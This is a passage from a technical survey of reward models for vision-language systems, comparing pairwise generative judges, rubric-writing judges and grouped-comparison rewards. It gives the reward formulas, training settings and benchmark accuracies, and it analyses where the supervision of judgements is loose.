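- an analysis that compares the answers on those criteria
- an overall score for each answer, from 1 to 10, inside a box command that a program can find

It also tells the judge to score as strictly as possible. If s⁺ is the score of the answer that people preferred and s⁻ the score of the other, the reward is

+1 if s⁺ > s⁻
−1 if s⁺ ≤ s⁻

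A tie counts as a failure, so the judge can't avoid the risk of a wrong choice by scoring both answers 7. Scores of 8 and 7 earn the same reward as scores of 10 and 1, so the judge learns which answer is better but not by how much.

For helpfulness, Zhou and colleagues train on 30,000 preference pairs from the public dataset Align-Anything, in which each input is an image with text and each output is text. The annotation standard emphasises instruction following, clarity and informativeness. The dataset also includes an overall score for each answer. They use these scores and the annotation standard to train a supervised judge for comparison, but the reinforcement learning reward uses only the preference. For safety, they use BeaverTails-V, which covers 20 categories of harmful request.

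| Setting for training the judge | Value |
|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 2 |
| Batch size | 360 |
| Sampled judgements per pair | 8 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 |
| Maximum length of a judgement | 2,048 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, with warm-up and cosine decay |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 |
| Clip range | 0.2 |

Training makes two passes over 30,000 pairs, with eight judgements per pair in each pass, for a total of 480,000 judgements in about 167 batches. The KL coefficient is a quarter of SPCT's, so the judge is freer to move away from its starting point.

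The released code gives a reward of 1 for the right order and 0 for anything else, whereas the paper's formula uses +1 and −1. This makes no difference under GRPO, which Zhou and colleagues mainly use, because the advantages don't depend on the scale or zero point of the rewards. If six of the eight judgements are right, each right one gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73 with either set of rewards.

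### Concision or detail

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the training with a photograph of an ice cream and a question about its flavour. Response 1 gives the flavour as strawberry. Response 2 describes the ice cream as pink, lists several flavours that could explain the colour, and gives strawberry or raspberry as likely. The annotator preferred response 2.

The judge produces two judgements of this pair. One favours response 1 because it is more concise and direct, and scores the responses 7 and 4. This order is wrong, so the reward is −1. The other favours response 2 because it is more detailed and gives a logical explanation. It scores the responses 3 and 8, which is the correct order, so the reward is +1.

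Suppose five of eight sampled judgements favour concision and three favour detail. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation 0.97, so the advantages are about −0.77 for the judgements favouring concision and +1.29 for those favouring detail. GRPO applies a judgement's advantage to every token in it. The update therefore makes the scores 3 and 8 more likely, along with the preceding words about detail and explanation. A label on two answers can thus change the criteria, even though nobody labels the criteria themselves, because their tokens receive the same advantage as the scores.

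If the annotator had preferred response 1, the same calculation would have reinforced concision. Either choice would be reasonable, because someone who wants a quick answer may prefer one word, while someone who cares about accuracy may prefer to be told that pink ice cream could be several flavours.

That last reason differs from a preference for detail, but training on this pair can't distinguish the two. Response 2 is more detailed, but it is also longer, more cautious and second in the prompt. A judgement that credits any of these features and scores response 2 higher earns +1. Other pairs are needed to tell the reasons apart, such as one where annotators rejected a long answer because it describes something that isn't in the image. There, judgements that favour accuracy earn the reward and those that favour length don't.

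Suppose that applying a criterion puts the answers in the right order on a share q of the pairs. The expected reward from using it is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

A judge earns an average reward of 0.4 with a criterion that predicts the label on 70% of pairs, and 0 with one that predicts it on half. Training therefore favours criteria that predict the labels, which is the reason to think a judge can recover the annotators' standards from their choices. But training can also reward shortcuts. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time, a judge that always picks the longer answer also earns 0.4 on average, and it can give "thoroughness" as its reason.

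### What the label supervises

The reward function in the released code finds the box in the judge's output, splits the contents at the comma and converts the parts to numbers. There must be exactly two numbers, and the higher one must belong to the preferred answer. A judgement that fails at any point gets 0. Zhou and colleagues state that they apply no other supervision to the judge's output, so the criteria, the weights and the analysis have no direct effect on the reward.

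An output containing only a box with 3 and 8 in it, and no criteria, would get full reward on the ice-cream pair. So would 3 and 800, because the code doesn't check the range. The judge presumably keeps writing criteria because the prompt includes an instruction to write them, the starting model usually follows instructions, and the KL penalty discourages large departures from that model. Writing criteria may also help the judge score correctly, in which case the reward indirectly reinforces the practice.

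One published example shows how loose this supervision is. A user supplies a screenshot of a cruise company's website and asks how to search for a ten-day cruise to Alaska. The preferred answer goes through the menus one by one. The rejected answer says that the site already advertises such a cruise, and gives a ship, a departure date and a price. The trained judge lists four criteria: step-by-step guidance, accurate instructions, completeness and clarity. It scores the rejected answer 4 and the preferred answer 8, which matches the order in the preference label.

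However, the judgement doesn't include the weight that the prompt required for each criterion. The analysis describes the rejected answer as too general but doesn't mention the ship, the date or the price, the claims that most need checking against the screenshot. The judgement would still earn the full reward.

The claim that such a judge has learned a principle is therefore an inference from its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues describe the annotators as following a set of principles, which reinforcement learning leads the judge to infer. We can observe only that the judge writes sensible criteria and that its scores often agree with the labels, and at least two other explanations fit those observations. The judge may form an overall preference first and then write criteria to suit it. Or it may write much the same criteria as before training, such as accuracy and clarity, while the training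 mostly improves how well it reads images.

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. One could edit the criteria in the middle of a judgement and see whether the scores change, or compare the criteria before and after training with the standard that the annotators used. Zhou and colleagues offer less direct evidence from accuracy on other datasets and from a test of supplied against self-written principles, which a later section examines. SPCT loses 2.4 points without principles, which is perhaps better evidence that the criteria help, at least in text. Even there, part of the benefit might come from letting the model write more before scoring.

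### Agreement between the reasoning and the verdict

Rewarding only the verdict can produce judgements that contradict themselves. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) saw this while training their judge, *R1-Reward*. They prompted the model to compare two responses and then answer "1" or "2", without allowing ties or listing criteria. During training, the model sometimes concluded in its analysis that response 2 was better but gave the verdict "1". If the label was also 1, the reward reinforced the whole output, including the contradictory analysis. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can learn to treat its reasoning as irrelevant, and may eventually fill the analysis with repetition or noise.

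Their remedy is a referee. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, reads each judgement and checks whether the verdict matches the analysis. The total reward is

result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

where result stands for a correct verdict and format for an output with the required marked sections. The consistency term multiplies the result, so it counts only when the verdict is right. If it were a separate bonus, a judge could collect it for a wrong verdict with a matching analysis, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding that.

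The referee checks only whether the verdict follows from the analysis. The two can be consistent even if the analysis describes an object that isn't in the image or favors a response because it is longer. Zhang and colleagues report that without this reward the judge hallucinated heavily and was hard to evaluate reliably, but they give no accuracy figure for that version, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

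In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to use the format of the judgement to make the verdict agree with the scores. Their judge, UnifiedReward-Think, scores each answer out of ten on several dimensions, adds up the scores and names a winner. For answers about images, the dimensions are semantic accuracy, factual correctness and clarity. In one example, the totals are 25 for answer 1 and 28 for answer 2, and the verdict is answer 2.

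The reward gives 1 for the right format and 1 for the right verdict, but it has no term for agreement between the verdict and the reasoning. The format reward only checks for the two marked sections, and nothing tests whether the sums are correct or whether the winner has the higher total. Wang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that the sums tie the verdict to the reasoning, so that checking the verdict also checks the reasoning. A short program could check the sums and totals, but a judge could still choose its winner first and pick the dimension scores to fit.

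The table shows what each method pays for a judgement in the correct format, taking each component of R1-Reward's formula as 0 or 1.

| Judgement | Generative RLHF-V | R1-Reward | UnifiedReward-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, matching analysis | +1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Right verdict, contradictory analysis | +1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict, matching analysis | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, contradictory analysis | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

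Only R1-Reward distinguishes the first two rows. In the ice-cream example, Generative RLHF-V would give the same reward to two analyses that score the long answer higher, even if one praises the short answer and the other praises the detail.

### How the two reasoning judges are trained

R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think begin by training on judgements written by GPT-4o, unlike the judge in Generative RLHF-V. For R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues collected about 200,000 preference pairs, roughly half from the human-annotated MM-RLHF data. GPT-4o wrote an analysis for each pair and had up to three attempts to reach the labelled verdict. They first trained the model on these analyses with supervised learning, then used reinforcement learning on only the pairs for which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed all three.

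The filter was meant to select difficult pairs, but it also selects mislabelled ones, because a good judge will keep disagreeing with a wrong label. The number of attempts is also a rough measure of difficulty, because GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, where repeated attempts should give nearly the same result.

Zhang and colleagues also had to change the learning algorithm. They started from Reinforce++, which standardises advantages across a whole batch, whereas GRPO standardises them within the group of answers to one question. Late in training, almost every verdict is right. If a batch has 255 right verdicts and one wrong one, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −16, which is large enough to destabilise training. Their version, StableReinforce, sets any advantage above 3 or below −3 to zero.

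With a reward of 0 or 1, a wrong verdict has an advantage of −√((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of verdicts in the batch that are wrong. When p is below 10%, this advantage is below −3, so the filter removes every wrong verdict in the batch. Training is then stable, but the judge no longer learns directly from its remaining mistakes.

StableReinforce's other change is to keep the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one between 1/1,000 and 1,000 before computing the loss. PPO's usual clipping doesn't limit the loss when the advantage is negative and this ratio is large. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a single token produces a loss of almost 20,000.

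On VL-RewardBench, the model's accuracy was 64.8% after supervised training and 71.9% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reached only 69.0% without the advantage filter and 67.4% without the limit on the ratio. With plain Reinforce++, the model's output collapsed into garbled text. A scalar model trained on the same 200,000 pairs got 56.4%. The reasoning model's lead over it may be mostly position bias, because the 71.9% fell to 50.8% in the *DT2IT-MRM* rerun described earlier. Position bias may also explain most of the gain from reinforcement learning.

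UnifiedReward-Think is trained in three steps. It starts from UnifiedReward, the earlier model that scores both answers and generated images, and learns the format from 5,000 GPT-4o judgements of generated images. It then judges about 100,000 pairs of images, videos and text answers, and Wang and colleagues fine-tune it on the judgements with the right verdict. Finally, they train it with GRPO on the pairs it got wrong, using eight samples per pair and a KL coefficient of 0.04. They leave easy pairs out of this last step on the grounds that the model has little left to learn from them and GRPO takes too much compute to use on them.

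| Version | VL-RewardBench, average of three categories |
|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 66.6% |
| After the GPT-4o examples | 66.0% |
| After fine-tuning on its own correct judgements | 69.3% |
| After GRPO | 72.3% |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO and no written reasoning | 67.4% |

The imitation step alone doesn't help, which fits the idea that it teaches only a format. Wang and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the gain comes from learning to reason, not just from reinforcing correct verdicts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the version without reasoning seems to have skipped the intermediate fine-tuning and gone straight to GRPO.

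When the trained judge gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, it still averages 71.3%, only one point lower than when it writes the reasoning first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that the model has internalised. Whatever the mechanism, most of the improvement doesn't depend on the judge writing its reasons at the time, so a higher score after this kind of training is weak evidence that the written reasons produce the verdict.

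The reward for later judges covers more than the verdict. *MJ1* (2026) adds a consistency reward to reduce position bias, while *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) and *Judging the Justification* (2026) supervise the quality of the rationale.

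## Reward models that write explicit rubrics

The judge in Generative RLHF-V writes its criteria partway through a judgement. Other designs put the criteria in a separate rubric that a developer can read, edit or reuse. A model can write a new rubric for each input, a method can distil one from a preference dataset, or a user can supply one in words. A rubric written for a single input can suit an unusual request, but nobody has checked it before the judge applies it. A developer can check a distilled rubric once and reuse it, but it then has to cover very different images, such as portraits and street signs. When a user supplies the criterion, the right verdict may differ from the one most people would choose.

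Much of this work is on judging generated or edited images, and less is on judging answers about images. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 judges on both and found a correlation of only 0.33 between accuracy on answers about images and accuracy on images made from captions.

### Scoring two images with RubricRM

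The judge that Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, trained writes a new rubric for every comparison. It compares two images made from the same caption, or two edits of the same source image, and works through these steps in a single output:

1. It analyses what the caption or editing instruction requires.
2. It picks three to five dimensions to judge.
3. It gives each dimension a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%.
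4. It scores each image from 0 to 4 on each dimension.
5. It adds up the weighted scores and chooses the image with the higher total.

The total for an image is

S = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of dimension i and sᵢ the image's score on it.

One published example has a caption about a cranberry bog flooded for harvest, with geese flying in a V. RubricRM's rubric gave weights of 30% to adherence to the caption, 30% to realism and detail, 20% to composition and 20% to logical consistency. Image A scored 4 on every criterion, for a weighted average of 4.00. Image B scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a weighted average of 1.10.

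The written scores show how the judge assigned points. Image B shows the flooded bog as horizontal stripes, and the judge deducts points for the stripes under caption adherence, composition and logical consistency. Under the prompt's instructions, each dimension should cover one distinct aspect, so the judge shouldn't deduct points for the same flaw three times. The repeated deduction doesn't change the result here, but it could decide a closer comparison.

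The formal definition of a rubric also includes a description of each score level for each dimension. But the prompt gives only one general scale, from failed to excellent, and neither of the two full published outputs adds levels for its own dimensions. RubricRM also has both images in its prompt when it sets the weights, so it could choose weights that suit an image it already favours.

### How the weights can reverse a verdict

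The following example is illustrative. Suppose a caption asks for a bakery with a sign reading "Fresh bread", and a judge gives two images these scores:

| Dimension | Image A | Image B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling of the sign | 4 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Layout | 3 | 4 | 20% | 30% |
| Realism | 2 | 4 | 30% | 50% |

With the first weights, A gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.2 and B gets 2.5, so A ranks higher. With the second weights, A gets 2.7 and B gets 3.4, so B does. The first set might suit someone making an advertisement, and the second someone who needs a background photograph. A developer can switch between them without running the model again, because the individual scores stay the same.

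The weights also vary by chance. Kan and colleagues sampled five rubrics for each instruction and found that the weights of matching dimensions differed by about ten percentage points on average. They call this small, but the common types of dimension have average weights of only 24% to 33% for generated images. In the bakery example, moving ten points from spelling to realism would cut A's lead from 0.7 to 0.2.

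The choice of dimensions varies less between samples. Rubrics for the same caption had a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for different captions of the same type and 0.56 for captions of different types. So the rubrics adapt to the input, though caption type makes only a small difference.

### Training RubricRM

Kan and colleagues derived rubrics from preference labels by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the caption, the images and the human choice, and having it write a rubric and scores that matched the choice. They discarded any output whose weighted totals contradicted the choice. The final data contain 31,835 pairs of generated images and 30,695 pairs of edited ones, mostly from public datasets.

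Because Gemini was given the answer in advance, it could pick dimensions that happened to favour the winner. Kan and colleagues also had Gemini, Claude and GPT models write rubrics for the same 400 comparisons. On average, two models' rubrics overlapped by about 53%, so quite different criteria can support the same human choice.

About half of the pairs go to supervised training, in which RubricRM learns to write the whole output. The rest go to GRPO. In this stage the rubric stays fixed, and the model writes only the analysis and scores. The reward compares the gap between the two images' scores on each dimension with the gap in Gemini's scores:

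R = Σ wᵢ · bᵢ · φᵢ, with bᵢ = 1 − |model's gap − Gemini's gap| / 8

The factor φ is 1 if the two gaps favour the same image or both indicate a tie, 0.6 if only one indicates a tie, and 0.1 if they favour opposite images. For a prompt about an overhead shot of a writer, the model chose the right image but ranked the two images in the opposite order from Gemini on how well they showed the theme. It received a reward of 0.63, but would have received the full reward if only the verdict counted.

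This reward contains more information than a preference label, but the extra information comes from Gemini, not people. The reward also doesn't directly train the model to write better rubrics, because every sample in a group uses the same rubric.

To stop GRPO from magnifying tiny reward differences, Kan and colleagues set the advantages to zero in any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.05. Without this filter, the average reward collapsed late in training.

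### RubricRM with and without the rubric

Multimodal RewardBench 2 is a newer benchmark that includes 1,000 pairs of generated images and 1,000 pairs of edited ones. The 9B version of RubricRM scored 72.0% on the generated images, compared with 69.2% for UnifiedReward-Flex, the best of the other reward models tested. On the edited images it scored 75.4%, compared with 67.2% for EditReward, a scalar model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a judge, scored 74.4% on the generated images and 74.9% on the edited ones.

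Kan and colleagues also trained the same base models on the same pairs to output only which image was preferred. Supervised training on rubrics did better in 11 of 12 comparisons across two model sizes and six tests. The exception was the 4B model on EditScore's benchmark of edited images, where training on labels alone scored 85.4% and training on rubrics scored 83.3%.

This is good evidence that Gemini's written outputs help, but it doesn't show whether the rubric itself helps. The model trained on rubrics also learned from Gemini's observations about each image, such as a distorted wing or a misspelt word. Training another model on free-form reasons from Gemini, with no dimensions or weights, would separate the two effects.

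### Distilling a rubric from human choices

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can derive criteria from as few as 100 preference pairs, without training the judge. First, a vision-language model receives a caption, two images and the human choice, and writes five candidate rubrics that explain the choice. Each criterion should be a yes-or-no check that makes sense for one image alone. A second call checks whether each rubric leads to the human choice, and the model revises those that fail, up to five times. About 87% pass on the first attempt, and the method discards fewer than 4%. Finally, a language model merges the surviving rubrics into one, which becomes part of the judge's prompt.

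Tian and colleagues describe the criteria as prompt-specific, but this is true only of the first two steps. The judge uses one stored rubric for each task. The rubric for generated images has ten themes with four tips each, covering subjects such as building facades, lighting, anatomy and legible text. A judge comparing the cranberry bog images would still get the tips about facades. The rubric has no numerical weights, so the judge must weigh the themes itself before ranking the two images.

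The check in the second step is fairly weak because it tests a rubric on the same pair that produced it. A criterion such as "has warm colours" could pass on that pair even if people usually prefer cooler images.

The table shows accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2. For RubricRM, "no rubric" means supervised training on labels alone. For the other judges, it means a direct prompt without the distilled rubric.

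| Judge | Generated, no rubric | Generated, rubric | Edited, no rubric | Edited, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricRM 9B, supervised stage | 66.4% | 70.3% | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6% | 62.7% | 59.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1% | 78.9% | 77.4% | 79.2% |

The distilled rubric helps every judge, and the weakest one most. A generic handwritten checklist would make the comparison more informative, since any detailed list of things to look for might help. The table also shows that the test setup can change which model leads. Gemini scores 77.4% on edited images here without a rubric, above RubricRM's best result of 75.4%. Kan and colleagues measured Gemini at 74.9% and so reported a lead for RubricRM.

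A rubric from one model can also help another. On HPDv3, a large set of human choices between generated images, Gemini's accuracy was 75.9% without a rubric and 79.2% with its own. A rubric from the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B gave just under half that gain, raising accuracy to 77.5%.

Tian and colleagues then used the judge's verdicts to train FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Its score on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when Gemini judged with the rubric and to 0.77 when Gemini judged without it. Most of the improvement came from having Gemini as the judge.

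### Rubrics and position bias

Giving a judge the distilled rubric only slightly reduces the effect of image order on its accuracy. On HPDv3, Gemini was 30.2 points more accurate with the images in their original order than in reverse, and the rubric reduced this gap to 27.8 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap fell from 34.6 to 31.6 points.

Human examples had a much larger effect. When Tian and colleagues added example choices with explanations to the prompt that generates the rubrics, the gaps fell to 8.9 points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen's average accuracy over both orders rose to 85.0%, compared with 70.2% for the automatic rubric. The examples came from the training split of the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other data. These results don't support the claim that automatic rubrics substantially reduce position bias.

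*GenAlign* trains a judge to write a rubric-based critique and then a verdict, using reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The training also includes a mechanism to reduce position bias, but the abstract doesn't specify how it works. One possible method is to reward the judge only when it picks the same response in both orders of presentation.

The abstract also describes a way to train a policy with fewer judgements, apparently by comparing each answer with a changing reference instead of with every other answer. With each comparison made in both orders, eight answers would need 16 judgements instead of 56. *GenAlign* claims state-of-the-art accuracy on multimodal reward benchmarks and gains for three vision-language models on seven tests. The abstract gives no training-data size, accuracy figures, named baselines or results without the rubric, so it is hard to tell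 how much either the rubric or the debiasing contributes.

### Checklists for answers about images

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to text answers. Its method, rDPO, uses a checklist for each image and question to build preference pairs for DPO. Several frontier models draft each checklist, and a further step merges the drafts. If the dataset has a trustworthy human answer, the models are shown it. The pool has about 300,000 questions with checklists, and developers can reuse it for any policy because the checklists don't depend on a particular model's answers.

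Each item has a criterion, a reference fact to check against and a weight from 1 (helpful) to 3 (key). Items are either essential or additional. An invented checklist for the parked motorcycle might look like this, with the marks a judge could give each answer:

| Item | Type | Weight | "A man" | "There is no rider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that nobody is on the motorcycle | Essential | 3 | 0 | 1 |
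| Does not assign a gender to a rider | Essential | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes that the motorcycle is parked | Additional | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The total is the weighted sum of the marks, so the first answer gets 0 and the second gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7.

In the actual method, the policy writes 32 answers to each question. The judge marks every item three times as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method keeps the median. Two answers can form a preference pair if they meet three conditions:

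- The preferred answer gets full marks on the essential items, with at most one half mark.
- The rejected answer fails an essential item, or gets half marks on at least two.
- The totals differ by at least 5.

The invented pair qualifies. For each question, the method keeps the four pairs with the widest gaps and uses each answer at most twice. It doesn't adjust the totals for checklist length, so a question whose weights add up to only 4 can never produce a pair.

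Yu and colleagues tested the checklists on two judges that had no special training for the task, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

| Benchmark | 30B, no checklist | 30B, checklist | 32B, no checklist | 32B, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.8% | 82.1% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.5% | 73.5% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.7% | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.9% |
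| VisionArena | 74.1% | 75.5% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| WildVision | 72.5% | 73.9% | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| Average | 71.7% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |

The smaller judge with a checklist nearly matches GPT-5.4, which averages 74.9%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead lowered the smaller judge's average to 69.2% but raised the larger judge's to 74.5%. The checklist therefore has only a small advantage for the larger judge. Both judges did worse with checklists on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

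The checklists may help partly because their reference facts describe what is in the image. If frontier models wrote the benchmark checklists, as they did for the training data, the Qwen judges received a stronger model's interpretation of each image. A test that kept the criteria but removed the facts would show how much this matters.

To test the preference pairs, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on questions about diagrams, charts and multi-step problems. Its average accuracy was 81.1% before training. DPO with pairs chosen by outcome-based filtering lowered this to 75.8%, while DPO with pairs chosen using checklists raised it only slightly, to 82.7%.

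A broader in-house test suggests that the distinction between essential and additional items matters. The policy scored 59.5 before training and 61.0 after training with the full method. Training without the distinction lowered the score to 58.4.

### Weighting a fixed list of dimensions

VL-MDR, Chen and colleagues' scalar model, uses something like a rubric without writing any text. It selects from its 21 dimensions and weights them using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the answer begins. It therefore judges both answers by the same standards, which neither answer can influence. In RubricRM, by contrast, the rubric comes after the two images, so the images can influence it.

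Chen and colleagues collected 414,200 preference pairs from seven datasets. For each pair, three open vision-language models listed the relevant dimensions and compared the answers on them. Chen and colleagues then dropped the pairs on which the models' judgments differed from each other or from the original label, which left about 321,300. This should remove many wrong labels, but it probably also removes hard cases that the human labeled correctly and the models got wrong.

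VL-MDR's dimensions have very different amounts of training data. Object location makes up 16.7% of the labels, or about 161,000, while code and sequence reasoning makes up 0.1%, or roughly 1,000. The score for code is therefore probably less reliable, even though it looks the same as any other score. A developer can change the weights, but adding a dimension requires more labels and more training.

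On VL-RewardBench, VL-MDR scores 73.1% across all pairs and 71.8% averaged over the three categories. Skywork-VL Reward scores 73.0% and 68.8%, and UnifiedReward-Think scores 71.5% and 71.8%, so VL-MDR roughly matches the better of the two on each measure. The closest test of removing the rubric is the single-score version described earlier, which scored about 6 points lower when trained on the same smaller dataset.

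### Criteria in a user's own words

In *Omni-Reward*, the criterion is part of the judge's input. One example asks what techniques a painting uses to convey emotion. The first answer describes brushstrokes and contrasting colours, and the second compares the painting to a restless dream. The first is better if the user wants technical art history, but the second is better if they want emotional commentary for a public exhibition. A judge that ignores the criterion would prefer the same answer in both cases, so it can be right in only one.

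Jin and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,725 comparisons covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, each judged by a stated criterion. Annotators wrote the criteria by hand, and three people labelled each comparison, with ties allowed. Their training data contain 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a stated criterion. GPT-4o wrote the criteria for those 69,000 pairs, and three other models checked that they matched the labels.

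The scalar reward model starts from MiniCPM-o-2.6, is trained on all the data, and outputs a score based on a criterion given in its system message. The generative reward model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is trained with GRPO on 10,000 examples, and writes its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows the accuracy of both models with ties included.

| Judge | Answers about images | Images from captions | Edited images |
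|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, before training | 51.9% | 47.4% | 39.3% |
| Scalar judge, ordinary pairs only | 49.8% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Scalar judge, all data | 60.2% | 58.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 53.0% | 60.5% | 41.1% |
| Generative judge | 56.1% | 61.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.6% | 61.7% | 65.9% |

Training on 69,000 pairs with stated criteria made a large difference for answers about images. Without them, the scalar judge did slightly worse than the model it started from. The pairs had no benefit for images made from captions. Over all nine tasks in the benchmark, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 58.7% without them. The pairs also enlarge the dataset by more than a quarter, so some of the gain on answers about images might come from having more data.

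The scalar judge's lead over the generative one on answers doesn't show which design is better, because the two have different base models and very different amounts of data. Jin and colleagues also chose the tie threshold that gave the scalar models their highest accuracy on the test, an adjustment that couldn't help the generative models.

On VL-RewardBench, which has no user criteria, the scalar judge gets 76.3% across all pairs but 66.8% when averaged over the categories. It gets 89.3% on hallucination and 50.8% on general instructions. Its training data includes 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, which probably explain part of the difference because some of the hallucination questions also come from that dataset.

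## Training a vision-language model on pairwise judgements

The judge in Generative RLHF-V compares two answers at a time, but GRPO needs a reward for every answer in a group. A verdict that B beats A isn't enough to set those rewards, because it doesn't show where a third answer ranks or whether B is good or just less bad than A.

The judge's scores from 1 to 10 don't solve the problem, because a 6 may not mean the same thing in two comparisons. Each score depends on the other answer in the prompt, and training checked only which score was higher. The same answer might get 3 beside a good answer and 7 beside a terrible one. If a developer compared A with B and C with D, then used the four scores as rewards, C could get a higher reward than A only because D was very poor.

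### Averaging over the group

In the second stage of their method, Zhou and colleagues use grouped comparison to deal with this. The policy writes k answers to a question, and the judge compares each answer with every other in both orders. An answer's reward is the average of all the scores it receives:

S(yᵢ) = 1/(2(k − 1)) · Σ [ s(yᵢ | yᵢ, yⱼ) + s(yᵢ | yⱼ, yᵢ) ], summed over all j ≠ i

Here s(yᵢ | yᵢ, yⱼ) is the score of answer i when it comes first in the prompt, and s(yᵢ | yⱼ, yᵢ) is its score when it comes second. Each answer is compared twice with each of the k − 1 others, so the divisor is 2(k − 1).

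A simplified judge shows why the average works. Suppose answer i has quality qᵢ, an opponent of quality qⱼ lowers its score by c·qⱼ, and the judge adds b to whichever answer comes second. If Q is the sum of all k qualities, the average is

S(yᵢ) = qᵢ · (1 + c/(k − 1)) − c·Q/(k − 1) + b/2

The multiplier on qᵢ and the last two terms are the same for every answer in the group. GRPO removes the two terms when it subtracts the group's mean and removes the multiplier when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages depend only on the qualities.

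Real judges are less regular, and averaging can't remove an error that recurs in every comparison. If the judge misreads the photograph, it may make the same mistake when comparing an answer with each of the k − 1 other answers. The rewards are also relative to the policy's current answers. If those answers all improve together, the average reward may barely change, so it is a poor measure of progress.

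### Four answers about an ice cream

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the ice-cream photograph from the earlier example. Answer A gives the flavour as strawberry. Answer B gives strawberry as a guess, with the explanation that the colour is pink mixed with purple. The other two answers are poor. One is a claim to see nothing in the image, and the other is a remark that three ice creams look yummy. The table lists each answer's scores against the other three in alphabetical order.

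| Answer | Scores when first | Scores when second | Average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 6, 7 | 2, 6, 6 | 5.00 | +0.24 |
| B | 7, 9, 8 | 8, 8, 9 | 8.17 | +1.53 |
| C | 3, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2.00 | −0.99 |
| D | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.50 | −0.78 |

Answer A gets 2 or 3 against B but 6 or 7 against C and D, so no single comparison would have given a fair reward. The four averages have a mean of 4.42 and a standard deviation of 2.45, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training then makes B much more likely and A slightly more likely.

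A simpler scheme would count wins, with a tie as half a win. A would then have four wins out of six, and its advantage would rise from 0.24 to 0.47, because a count ignores B's five-point lead over A. Averaging the scores keeps that information, although the gaps between scores may mean little if the judge was trained only to rank.

### What the comparisons cost

The formula requires k(k − 1) judgements per question. The code printed in the paper halves this number by comparing each pair only once, in the order the policy generated the answers. Zhou and colleagues present this code as their implementation, so their results probably come from it.

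If each pair is judged in only one order, position bias no longer cancels. The first answer in the group comes first in all its comparisons, and the last answer always comes second. If the judge adds b to the score of whichever answer comes second, five answers get average bonuses of 0, b/4, b/2, 3b/4 and b. The sampling order is unrelated to content, so this adds noise rather than a consistent preference for some kind of answer. In the ice-cream example, A's advantage would be 0.39 with the pairs in alphabetical order and 0.04 with every pair reversed.

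The code also gives 0 to any unfinished answer and leaves it out of the comparisons. Since the judge's scale starts at 1, an unfinished answer normally ranks below every finished one. The policy has a limit of 512 tokens, so this rule presumably discourages very long answers.

The table shows how many times the reward model has to run for one question.

| Method | 4 answers | 5 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
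|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped comparison, both orders | 12 | 20 | 56 | 240 |
| Grouped comparison, one order | 6 | 10 | 28 | 120 |
| Comparison with one reference answer, both orders | 8 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Scalar model, one answer at a time | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Scalar model, all answers together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*GenAlign* appears to use the third method.

A training run also takes more compute with a generative judge. Zhou and colleagues use five answers per question and 360 questions per batch, or 1,800 answers. Comparing every pair of answers to the same question takes 3,600 judgements, even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. If the judge keeps the 2,048-token limit from its own training, it could generate up to eight times as much text as the policy.

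### Does grouping make the scores more accurate?

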